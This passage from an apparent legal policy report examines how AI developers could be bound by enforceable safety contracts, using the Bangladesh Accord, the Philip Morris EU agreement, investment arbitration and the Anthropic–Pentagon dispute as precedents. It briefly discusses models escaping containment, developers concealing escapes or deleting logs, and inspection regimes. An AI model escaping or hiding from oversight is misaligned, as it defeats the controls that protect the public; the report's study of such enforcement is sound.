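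The cases show that a private organisation in one country can use a safety contract to make a company in another country pay. But $2 million shared among 150 factories is only about $13,000 each, which would not cover much of the cost of sprinklers or structural work. The unions also had free legal representation from a large American law firm, as IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges. Because both brands settled, no tribunal has decided how much a brand must contribute before repairs count as "financially feasible" for its supplier.

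### Repairs, costs and resistance

When the agreement ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in their first inspections, by the Accord's own count. Many factories had missed their deadlines, and far fewer than 85% had finished every repair. Still, few voluntary schemes can report a comparable figure, because few publish what each site has to fix.

Critics complained that the factories paid for most of the safety improvements. The Accord let each brand choose how to help, through better prices, loans, joint investments or direct payment, and set no minimum amount. The labour scholar Mark Anner found in 2018 that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza. If so, many owners were paying for new fire doors while their income fell. An AI agreement could create a similar problem if it made developers responsible for security at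 the data centres they rent but did not specify who pays for improvements.

It also took a catastrophe, at Rana Plaza, to get many brands to sign the Accord. Campaigners and unions had offered them an earlier version for two years. Gap helped to shape the text, then announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network that took part in the talks. A fire killed at least 112 workers at another factory the next month, but by the time of Rana Plaza only PVH and Tchibo had signed, too few for the agreement to take effect.

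Bangladesh's government and factory owners came to resent the Accord's foreign inspectorate, which could make a factory lose its customers. Officials argued that national regulators were ready to take over, but the unions disagreed. In 2018, after a factory owner sued, the High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to stop operating in the country by the end of November. Appeals delayed the closure. Under a later deal with the manufacturers' association, the Accord handed its inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Factory owners share control of the council with brands and unions, so they now help oversee the inspectors of their own factories.

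The contract survived this because the brands' promises did not depend on who carried out the inspections. A second Accord had already continued the programme in 2018, and the International Accord replaced it in September 2021. The latest version took effect on 1 November 2023 for three years and extends automatically for three more. It is a framework with a separate agreement for each country. According to IndustriALL, more than 100 brands had signed the Pakistan agreement again by early 2026, but four declined, including Hugo Boss and LPP. The International Accord now has 300 signatory brands, whose suppliers in Bangladesh and Pakistan employ more than 3.4 million workers in over 2,000 factories.

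### The Philip Morris agreement

In the 1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of genuine branded cigarettes into Europe without paying tax. From 2000 onwards, the European Community (later part of the EU) and ten of its member states sued several manufacturers in American courts over smuggling and money laundering. A court in New York dismissed the smuggling claims in 2002 because American courts do not have to enforce foreign tax claims, and an appeal court agreed in January 2004. The Community and the member states could still refile some of the other claims.

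Six months later Philip Morris International settled. The European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004) ended the lawsuits against the company, without admission of liability, in return for twelve years of duties and payments. The European Commission (2004) announced that the payments could total about $1.25 billion. The company would pay $250 million within 60 days, $150 million after one year, $100 million after two, and $75 million on each of the next ten anniversaries, with adjustments for market share.

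Some of the duties began as company policy. In 1999 Philip Morris Companies, then the parent company, instructed managers to sell only to approved customers and only in amounts that a market could legitimately absorb. The contract turned these instructions into obligations to governments. Philip Morris also had to put scannable codes on most cases of cigarettes, restrict cash payments and report its compliance every year.

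If the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, thought the company was not meeting its obligations, it could send a written complaint, which the company had 30 days to answer. If the dispute was still unresolved after 60 days, the Commission could ask an arbitrator to order the company to comply or to give OLAF access to its premises and records. New York law governed these disputes, so enforcing the agreement did not require anyone to accept that a company can hold duties under international law.

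The parent company, by then called Altria, added a guarantee that it would make the same terms apply to any other subsidiary that began selling cigarettes in the EU. The seabed contracts lack such a guarantee.

### The payment for one seizure

The contract required Philip Morris to pay when customs officers seized at least 50,000 of its genuine cigarettes at once. The company owed the taxes and duties that a legal sale would have produced, less any already paid. It owed an additional four times that amount if the seizure took the year's total above a baseline of 90 million cigarettes.

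A standard shipping container holds about 10 million cigarettes. Suppose that customs officers find one full of genuine Marlboros, and that the taxes and duties would have been €150 per 1,000 cigarettes, or €3 a packet. The basic payment is 10,000 × €150, or €1.5 million. The full bill depends on how much customs has already seized that year:

| Seized earlier in the year | Total with this container | Basic payment | Extra payment | Total owed |
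|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 50 million | €1.5 million | None | €1.5 million |
| 85 million | 95 million | €1.5 million | 4 × €1.5 million = €6 million | €7.5 million |

In the second case, only 5 million of the cigarettes are above the baseline, but the text appears to apply the extra charge to the whole container.

Philip Morris owed the money even if it had followed every rule in the contract, so the governments did not have to prove wrongdoing. There were exceptions, for example if the company could show that the cigarettes had been stolen. It owed nothing for counterfeits. If the two sides disagreed about whether cigarettes were genuine, an independent laboratory decided, and the losing side paid the laboratory's fee. These terms left little to argue about. The payment was usually several times the profit on the cigarettes, which also gave the company a reason to watch its distributors.

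### What the payments achieved

Member states reported seizing 116 million genuine Philip Morris cigarettes in 2006 and 19 million in 2014, a fall of about 85%, according to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016). Seizures of all brands fell by only about 30% over roughly the same period. The Commission accepts that it cannot prove the agreement caused the difference, but thinks it plausible that tighter control by the company and stronger enforcement drove smugglers towards other products.

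The illegal market did not shrink overall. Smugglers turned to "cheap whites", little-known brands from manufacturers that had signed nothing. Similar contracts with Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco did not help against cheap whites either. A safety contract with a few AI developers could have the same weakness if customers who wanted fewer safeguards moved to developers that had not signed it.

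The penalty was also weaker than it looked. By February 2016 Philip Morris had paid €68.2 million for seizures, compared with about $1 billion in annual payments that governments received after legal fees, so most of the money did not depend on how many cigarettes reached smugglers. The fivefold charge never applied. In 2014 the parties raised the baseline to 450 million cigarettes in return for extending the seizure payments to every member state, although customs seized only 19 million that year.

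Monitoring was also limited. OLAF had two full-time staff for all four tobacco agreements, while Philip Morris's factories and distribution channels spanned more than 100 countries. The Commission admits that it invested too little in audits. Inspection rights have little effect without enough staff to use them, and an AI inspectorate would need specialists who are far more expensive than those in a customs office.

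### Why the agreement lapsed

The contract expired on 9 July 2016. It did not extend automatically and required the parties only to meet and try in good faith to reach another agreement. That March the European Parliament had voted by 414 to 214, with 66 abstentions, against renewal (*Resolution on the tobacco agreement (PMI agreement)*, 2016). The Commission told the company on 5 July that it would not extend the deal, according to Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016).

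The European Parliament's *Tobacco agreement (PMI agreement)* (2016) gives the main reasons against renewing the contract. It did not cover cheap whites, and new legislation would soon require every manufacturer to track its products. Members also feared that renewal would breach the WHO's tobacco treaty, which limits governments' dealings with the industry, and that the industry's money partly financed OLAF. The Commission denied that OLAF received any of it.

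The new EU tracking rules for cigarettes did not apply until May 2019, which left a gap of almost three years. The Parliament called on Philip Morris to continue its own tracking in the meantime, but this was only a request, whereas an arbitrator could have enforced the earlier duty. An AI safety contract should stay in force until equivalent legislation applies, rather than end on a fixed date.

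### Who could hold an AI developer to its contract

Both contracts had a named counterparty with a reason to complain. The unions represented workers whose lives were at risk, and the governments were losing tax revenue. The duties were also measurable, since an inspector could check whether a factory had installed fire doors by the deadline and a customs officer could count cigarettes. Only the Philip Morris contract set in advance what the company would pay for a failure, so the unions had to bargain over what the brands should pay.

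A duty to report an escaped model within 72 hours is also measurable, and a contract could set a penalty for breaching it. Philip Morris could not avoid payment by keeping quiet, because customs officers found the smuggled cigarettes themselves, but an AI developer could often hide an escape. The contract should therefore charge heavily for an escape that somebody else discovers after the deadline, and little or nothing for one that the developer reports on time. Cloud companies and inspectors with access to the developer's logs would have to detect unreported escapes. A laboratory could settle disputes over whether a model found on outside servers was a copy of the developer's.

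Finding a counterparty with a strong enough motive to sue is harder. Trade unions are a less natural choice than they were in Bangladesh, because most people an escaped model could harm do not work for the developer. Employees would be more useful as witnesses than as counterparties. Insurers and large customers have money at stake, but a developer could satisfy insurers with a higher premium and customers with a discount, and neither group has much reason to care about harm to strangers.

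Rival developers would know what to look for in an inspection, and they have a reason to look carefully because they lose business when a competitor skips an expensive precaution. However, two rivals that have both broken the rules may prefer to ignore each other's violations. Competition authorities may also object to contracts in which developers police one another.

An agreement with foreign governments would most closely match the Philip Morris case. They can pay for lawyers and experts, and their citizens are among those at risk. A group of them would also be harder for the developer's host state to pressure than a single one. But the European governments could calculate the tax they had lost, whereas a disaster that has not happened leaves a finance ministry with no losses to recover. A government that hopes for a new data centre may also decide not to confront the developer.

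A foundation set up for the purpose could make up for some of this reluctance. Its charter would require it to pursue breaches, and developers would pay its costs in advance under a fixed formula, as the brands did for the Accord's inspectors. But the foundation itself would lose nothing if a developer broke the contract, so a timid board might let cases drop. The best arrangement is probably for both a group of governments and a foundation to sign, each with its own right to bring a claim. Neither should be able to sign away the claims of people the developer has harmed.

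A developer would still need a reason to sign. The brands signed after the Rana Plaza disaster, and Philip Morris signed to end a lawsuit. A government with a strong claim for damages against a developer could offer to settle it in exchange for safety duties, but such claims usually arise only after something has gone wrong. The agreement can be drafted before then. The unions could present a contract three weeks after Rana Plaza because they had been working on its terms for two years.

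## Using arbitration to judge a breach and collect

A developer's promise to pay for a breach is useful only if somebody can rule that the breach happened and then collect the money. Arbitration can do both across borders. Investment arbitration, which foreign investors use to sue states, is its most developed form for disputes between companies and governments. Companies have nearly always been the claimants, but much of the system can also be used against them.

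### How a company sues a state

Texaco could take Libya to arbitration because its oil concessions provided for it. Under an investment treaty, a company can sue a state with which it has no contract at all. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank group, handles many of these cases. More than 150 states, including the United States and China, have joined its founding treaty, the ICSID Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1965 Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1965). A typical case has five steps:

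1. **Offer.** Two states sign an investment treaty. Each promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Each also makes a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor from the other state.
2. **Acceptance.** An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, perhaps decades later. After that, neither side can withdraw its consent alone.
3. **Tribunal.** Normally each side appoints one arbitrator and the two sides agree on a third. If they have no tribunal after 90 days, either side can ask the chairman of ICSID's council to fill the empty seats. A respondent that stays away cannot stop the case.
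4. **Award.** The arbitrators decide by majority and give reasons. No court can hear an appeal, though a special committee can annul the award on five narrow grounds, such as corruption.
5. **Enforcement.** Courts in every member state must enforce the sums awarded as if their own final judgment had ordered them.

Investors can therefore enforce promises in a treaty they never signed, but this doesn't show that the treaty also places duties on them. The state makes all its promises in advance, while the investor's only promise is to arbitrate once it has filed a claim.

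### Argentina's claim over the right to water

A state sued by an investor can try to bring a counterclaim, its own claim within the same case. *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) concerned a water and sewage concession in Greater Buenos Aires. Two Spanish shareholders in the local operating company sued Argentina under its investment treaty with Spain after the concession collapsed. Argentina counterclaimed for up to $191.75 million, arguing that the shareholders had failed to make promised investments and so had violated residents' human right to water. EJIL: Talk!'s *Urbaser v Argentina* (2017) describes the award as the first to discuss such a counterclaim in detail.

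The tribunal found in its award, available from ICSID, that it had the power to hear the counterclaim because the treaty covered disputes "in connection with investments" and let either party take them to arbitration. The shareholders argued that they had accepted Argentina's offer to arbitrate only for their own claims, but the arbitrators answered that an investor cannot accept only part of an offer.

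They also held that a company can owe duties under international law. In their view, a duty not to destroy other people's rights can bind companies directly. A duty to provide something, such as drinking water, falls on the state, and a company owes it only if a contract or national law imposes it. Argentina complained that the operator had not extended the network as the concession required. It could not identify any international rule that placed the same duty on the shareholders, so its counterclaim failed. The tribunal found that Argentina had treated the shareholders unfairly, but awarded them no damages.

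By this reasoning, a developer has no general duty under international law to report an escaped model within 72 hours, because reporting requires it to act. The duty has to come from a treaty addressed to developers, a contract or a national statute. A ban on releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons would be closer to the kind of duty the arbitrators thought could apply directly. But they did not need that part of their reasoning to decide the case, and other tribunals are free to disagree.

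### Ecuador's claims over oil pollution

Ecuador did better by relying on its own law. The oil companies Perenco and Burlington, a subsidiary of the American company ConocoPhillips, were partners in two oil blocks in the Amazon. Both brought ICSID cases in 2008 over a 99% tax on windfall profits and later added claims over the loss of the blocks. Ecuador counterclaimed for polluted soil and groundwater and for neglected equipment. It sought $2.8 billion from Burlington, according to Aceris Law's *Successful State Counterclaims in Investor-State Arbitration* (2017), and $2.5 billion from Perenco, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog.

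| Case | Awarded to the state | Source of the company's duty | Awarded to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urbaser v. Argentina* | Nothing | International law, but the tribunal found no such duty | No damages |
| *Burlington v. Ecuador* | $41.8 million | Ecuadorian law on environmental harm; for equipment, also the oil contracts | $380 million |
| *Perenco v. Ecuador* | $54 million | Oil contracts that required compliance with Ecuadorian environmental law | $449 million |

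The amounts awarded to the companies come from IISD's *Ecuador awarded USD41 million in counterclaim against U.S. oil and gas company* (2017) and *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019). In *Arbitraje internacional Perenco c. República del Ecuador* (2019), Ecuador's state legal office (the Procuraduría General del Estado) gives a higher figure for what Perenco owed, $60.7 million, because it includes legal costs.

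Burlington's bill included $39.2 million for environmental damage and $2.6 million for equipment. The company had admitted responsibility for only about $1.1 million. Under Ecuadorian law, companies are strictly liable for environmental harm, so the state did not have to prove carelessness. As with the Philip Morris contract, nobody had to decide whether the company owed anything under international law.

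In May 2011 Burlington agreed in writing that the tribunal could decide Ecuador's counterclaims, so the tribunal did not have to settle whether the company had consented. Ecuador gave up the right to bring the counterclaims anywhere else. The parties also agreed that the decision would bind the rest of the ConocoPhillips group. This solves a problem with the seabed contracts, which bind only the subsidiary that signed.

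Evidence was easier to find than it would be in an AI case. The arbitrators spent four days in 2015 touring oil sites, where the contamination was still in the ground years after the companies had left. A developer can delete the logs of an escaped model in minutes. A contract should require the developer to preserve these logs and let the tribunal assume that any missing logs would have counted against the developer.

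Ecuador also had an easy way to collect, because it owed both companies far more than they owed it. ConocoPhillips announced a $337 million settlement from which Ecuador had already deducted the $42 million it was owed. In its *Petition to Enforce Arbitral Award* (2019), Perenco asked a court in Washington to enforce its award. Lexis Legal News lists a request by Ecuador for a similar deduction among the case documents. Neither case tested whether a state could find and seize the assets of a company to which it owed nothing.

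### Why counterclaims usually fail

Many investment treaties do not let a state bring a counterclaim. In *Roussalis v. Romania* (2011), the treaty allowed arbitration only over disputes about the state's obligations, so the majority refused to hear Romania's counterclaim against a Greek investor. Michael Reisman, the arbitrator who disagreed, thought that an investor who chooses ICSID also accepts counterclaims, since Article 46 of the ICSID Convention provides for them. But that article covers only counterclaims "within the scope of the consent of the parties", so the treaty's wording still matters.

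A state that gets past this obstacle may still fail, whichever law it relies on. If it relies on its general national law, the tribunal may decide that the counterclaim is not closely enough connected to the investor's claim and belongs in national courts. This happened to the Czech Republic in *Saluka* and to Mongolia in *Paushok*. If it relies on international law, that law may contain no suitable duty for companies, as Argentina found.

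### Investor duties in newer treaties

Some governments have begun writing duties for investors into investment treaties. Morocco and Nigeria signed the best-known example in December 2016. Its preamble sets out the aim of an "overall balance" between the rights and obligations of states and investors (World Trade Institute, *Morocco – Nigeria BIT* (2016)). Onuoma's *Investment Policy in Nigeria* explains that investors must assess the social effects of their projects and take precautions against environmental harm. They must also uphold human rights. According to BusinessDay, several of these duties had appeared in a 2008 West African regional act.

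Article 20 lets people harmed by an investment sue the investor for compensation in its home state, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Using investment treaties to hold companies accountable*. A similar article in an AI treaty would let foreigners sue an American developer in American courts over an escaped model, if the United States had joined the treaty.

The Morocco–Nigeria treaty has weaknesses, though. It leaves breaches of investor duties to national courts and does not expressly allow counterclaims. *The 2016 Morocco–Nigeria Bilateral Investment Treaty* (ICSID Review, 2019) finds many of its provisions so vague that arbitrators will have to decide what they mean. The treaty was still not in force more than six years after it was signed, according to a 2023 list by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. IISD's *The 2016 Morocco–Nigeria BIT* reports that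 African governments had become more reluctant to ratify investment treaties.

Other treaties are less ambitious but more practical. The treaty between Iran and Slovakia, in force since 2017, lets a state bring a counterclaim against an investor that has failed to comply with the state's law. This wording removes the argument over consent to counterclaims, but the state still has to wait for the investor to sue.

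### A standing offer from the developer

Article 36 of the ICSID Convention lets a state file the first claim against a company that has agreed to arbitration in advance. Gabon filed one against a French company in 1976, and Tanzania's state electricity company filed one in 1998 over a private power plant. Such cases are rare because investment treaties contain only the state's consent to arbitration.

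A safety agreement could reverse the usual arrangement by having the developer make the offer. The developer would agree, in its contract or in a declaration deposited with a neutral government, to arbitrate safety disputes with an international agency and any government on an agreed list. The agency or a listed government could accept by filing a claim. Article 25 prevents withdrawal only after both sides have consented, so the developer should promise to keep the offer open for a fixed period. It should also remain answerable afterwards for anything it did during that period.

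ICSID would suit only some of these disputes. The case must arise directly out of an investment, and one side must be a state or a public body that a state has designated, so an international agency could not use it. France could use ICSID in a dispute with an American developer over a data centre in France, but probably not over a model trained and tested in Texas.

The agreement could instead provide for arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the two Bangladesh Accord cases. Its rules for disputes between companies and international organisations do not require an investment to be involved. The winner would collect by relying on the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

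### Collecting from a developer abroad

*Contracting States* lists 172 states that have joined the New York Convention. The convention's text, in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), requires these states' courts to enforce arbitral awards made in other countries unless one of a short list of defences applies. The courts may not impose much heavier conditions or fees on these awards than on domestic ones.

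Suppose an American developer conceals a model's escape, and a tribunal in Geneva orders the developer to pay an international agency $200 million. If the developer refuses, the agency can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in any member state where the developer has property. If the court accepts the award, the agency can use that country's ordinary debt-collection methods, such as freezing a bank account.

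The difficulty is finding property that belongs to the right company. Large developers usually work through many subsidiaries, and an award against the parent does not normally let anyone seize what a subsidiary owns. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries. The main possibilities are:

| Asset | What the agency could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
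| Foreign bank accounts | Freeze them and take the money | The developer can move the money first |
| Payments due from foreign customers | Order customers to pay the agency | A subsidiary may be the one that sends the bills |
| Shares in foreign subsidiaries | Seize and sell them | They may be hard to value and sell |
| Chips and data centres abroad | Seize and sell them | A cloud company or a lender may own them |
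| Patents and trademarks | Seize and sell them | Rights are limited to one country, and sales are slow |
| Model weights | Nothing, if the contract is well drafted | A sale could put a dangerous model in worse hands |

The contract should make every important subsidiary a guarantor, so that the agency can collect from whichever one has money. Better still, the developer could deposit money with a bank in a neutral country, and the bank would pay the agency when shown an award. The agency would then have to search for assets only if the award exceeded the deposit. Oil tankers must carry insurance for a similar reason.

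Most of an American developer's assets would be in the United States. American courts enforce awards under both conventions, and the holder of a New York Convention award has three years to apply. The developer might pay before a court orders it to, since an unpaid award could worry lenders and would be awkward to explain to shareholders.

Arbitration awards are easiest to enforce when they order the payment of money. The ICSID Convention requires the losing side to comply with the whole award, but it requires courts to enforce only the sums owed. The New York Convention has no such limit, but a judge may hesitate to supervise an order to stop a training run in another country. The contract could therefore set a daily payment for breaching each duty, so that a developer that kept inspectors out would owe more every day.

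### The developer's defences

A developer can resist a New York Convention award on the grounds in Article V, most of which concern basic fairness. It could prove, for example, that it received no proper notice of the case, that the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, or that a court in the country of arbitration had set the award aside. It cannot ask the enforcing court to correct the tribunal's findings of fact. UNCTAD's *Recognition and Enforcement of Arbitral Awards* explains that the grounds are meant either to guarantee fair procedure or to protect the enforcing state's vital interests.

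A court may refuse to enforce an award that would violate its country's public policy. A developer would probably argue that paying a foreign body, or disclosing information to it, would harm national security. An American contractor made a similar argument in *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974). It had left a paper mill project in Egypt when war broke out in 1967, and Egypt then cut diplomatic relations with the United States. The contractor argued that enforcing an award to its Egyptian customer would go against American foreign policy. The appeal court enforced the award because the exception applies only when enforcement would violate a country's most basic ideas of morality and justice.

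An AI case could be harder if the award ordered a developer to hand over details of a model that the American military uses. An award of money for a late report would be much like the Egyptian one. The size of the payment could also make an award harder to enforce, because some countries object to private penalties. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. The contract should therefore explain how the fixed sums relate to the cost of investigating and containing an incident.

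Each country reserves some subjects, such as criminal guilt, for its own courts, and arbitrators cannot decide them. Public importance alone does not prevent arbitration. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court let arbitrators in Japan decide claims under American competition law. Arbitrators could probably decide whether a developer owed money for breaking a safety contract, but not whether it had committed a crime or should receive an export licence.

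The United States and China apply the New York Convention only to relationships that their own law considers commercial. A developer could argue that a promise to report dangerous incidents is regulatory, not commercial. In 1987 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that "commercial" does not cover disputes between foreign investors and host governments. A Chinese developer might ask for the same exclusion in a dispute with a foreign government.

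The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a group of lawyers published in 2019, address this problem by having the parties agree that their relationship is commercial. An AI contract should do the same. The claim would be more convincing if the developer received something of business value in return, such as a certificate that opened foreign markets. But the parties cannot settle the point by agreement alone, because the enforcing country's law defines what is commercial.

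### Companies have no sovereign immunity

A developer lacks the immunity from seizure that international law gives much state property, particularly embassies, warships and central bank reserves. Article 55 of the ICSID Convention preserves this immunity, so an investor can win an award against a state and still struggle to collect. In 2012 a fund that held unpaid Argentine debt persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release weeks later.

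State immunity exists because states are legally equal and should not judge one another. A private company has no such status, so its bank accounts and data centres are open to ordinary seizure. A state-owned developer might try to claim immunity, as might a government with equipment in a developer's data centre. The contract should include a waiver of immunity from any state-owned developer and identify government equipment in advance.

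### When developers sue over safety rules

Arbitration could also help developers resist regulation. If a government closed a data centre or banned a model, a foreign developer might sue for its losses under an investment treaty. Philip Morris tried this twice over tobacco rules.

In April 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packets for cigarettes. In February 2011 a Philip Morris company in Hong Kong bought the group's Australian business, and later that year it sued Australia under a treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 without deciding whether the packaging law was fair. It found that the group had abused its rights by reorganising mainly to gain access to the treaty when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia spent about A$24 million on its defence and recovered about half.

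Uruguay had to defend the substance of its rules. It required health warnings on 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand, because smokers might believe "light" versions were safer. Philip Morris sued through Swiss companies in 2010 and asked for about $22 million. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim and ordered the companies to pay Uruguay $7 million towards its costs. The arbitrators held that states may take reasonable measures in good faith to protect public health, and that Uruguay did not have to prove how many people each measure had stopped from smoking. One arbitrator, Gary Born, thought the one-version rule was arbitrary.

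The governments won both cases, but the cases took four and six years, and the threat of losing can discourage other countries from passing similar laws. New Zealand waited for the Australian litigation before it passed its own plain packaging law in 2016. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay Uruguay's legal costs, but a small country facing a rich AI developer might not find a similar donor.

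AI rules may also be harder to defend. Uruguay could point to decades of research on smoking and to the WHO's tobacco treaty. A government that closed a data centre to prevent an unprecedented disaster would have less evidence, and the developer could call experts who disagreed about the danger. An international safety agreement would help even if it placed no duty on the developer, because the government could show that its precautions followed an accepted standard.

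A government with a public-interest case against a company can still owe that company compensation. Ecuador had real pollution claims against Burlington and Perenco, but it owed them hundreds of millions of dollars for how it had treated their investments. A government that seized a developer's data centre without following its own law could owe a similar amount, even if the developer had hidden an escaped model.

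States can reduce the risk when they draft the agreement. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade treaty among mostly Pacific countries, lets governments block investor claims against tobacco controls. The parties to an AI agreement could adopt the same exception for safety measures and apply it to their existing investment treaties with one another. The developer's contract should also bar the developer and its subsidiaries from using any investment treaty to challenge an inspection, penalty or award under the contract. Tribunals might not always uphold that promise, so the contract should let the agency recover whatever the developer wins by breaking the promise.

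## What the host state can permit, forbid or override

A developer that signs a safety contract can perform it only if its host state allows it to. Most of the developer's engineers, computers and records are on that state's territory, and a private contract does not override a statute. If the government forbids the developer to report an escaped model, the developer has to break either the contract or the law, and its managers can be imprisoned only for breaking the law. The international agency would have a claim against the developer but not against the government, because the government promised nothing.

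Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that is party to a treaty cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. Unlike a developer, a state can change its laws to match its promises.

### Powers that can block performance

The two main host states, the United States and China, already have the legal powers they would need to block a safety contract:

| Power | United States | China | Possible effect on the contract |
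|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Export Control Law (2020); catalogue of restricted technologies | Stops the developer from showing technical details to foreign inspectors |
| Secrecy | Espionage Act (1917); rules on classified information | State Secrets Law (revised 2024); Data Security Law (2021) | Stops reports, inspections and testimony |
| Emergency production | Defense Production Act (1950) | National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Requires work that the developer promised to pause |
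| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Makes it illegal to pay or help the agency |
| Procurement | Two supply chain laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Cybersecurity Review Measures (2022) | Costs the developer customers if it keeps its promises |
| Competition law | Sherman Act (1890) | Anti-Monopoly Law (revised 2022) | Treats a joint slowdown as a cartel |

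Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so a Brazilian inspector reading code in a California office could need a licence. Much technology is not on the control list. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. A developer could receive such a letter after signing the contract but before the first inspection.

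Secrecy law restricts American developers less. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, so a developer's ordinary test logs do not become secret just because they are alarming. But a developer cannot freely disclose its work building models for the military or testing them on classified networks, and inspectors without American security clearances could not see that work.

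Chinese law goes further. The Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, though it is unclear whether an international AI agency would count as either. A 2021 regulation more specifically bars organisations that find an undisclosed software flaw from sharing it with anyone abroad except the product's supplier. If a model escaped through an unknown flaw in a cloud company's software, a Chinese developer could not legally tell the agency how it escaped.

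The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and complete them before their other work. Under Section 707, a company that obeys does not owe damages for the consequences. If the government ordered a developer to finish training a model during an agreed pause, the agency probably could not collect anything for the breach in an American court.

The US government could also act against the agency itself. In February 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to authorise sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and Americans may not provide funds or services to sanctioned officials. Similar sanctions on an AI inspectorate would stop an American developer from paying an award, or even its annual inspection fee.

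### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also pressure a developer without prohibiting anything. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the department use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and months of negotiations failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop these limits.

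On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targeted Anthropic's customers. They designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

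Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts have disagreed. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law as "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic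 might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

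Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an army faces real uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, and the worry would be greater if the developer had promised to pause whenever an international agency told it to. Anthropic at least set its own limits, whereas a pause clause would let foreigners stop an American supplier. A drafter could reduce the conflict by applying the pause only to new training, not to models that customers already use.

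Judge Lin's ruling might not protect such a developer. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but a court could treat a contract with a foreign body as ordinary business conduct. Anthropic also puts its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars, and a developer facing losses on that scale for honouring a safety contract might prefer to break it and pay the agency $200 million.

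### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that slower AI development gives subscribers less for their money.

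The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", in the words of the complaint (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object if a company slows down alone, or if the companies ask the government for rules or an exemption. Much of their evidence is public, since the complaint draws on the companies' own statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It is far from certain that a few approving posts amount to an agreement, but a signed contract would remove that doubt.

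Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

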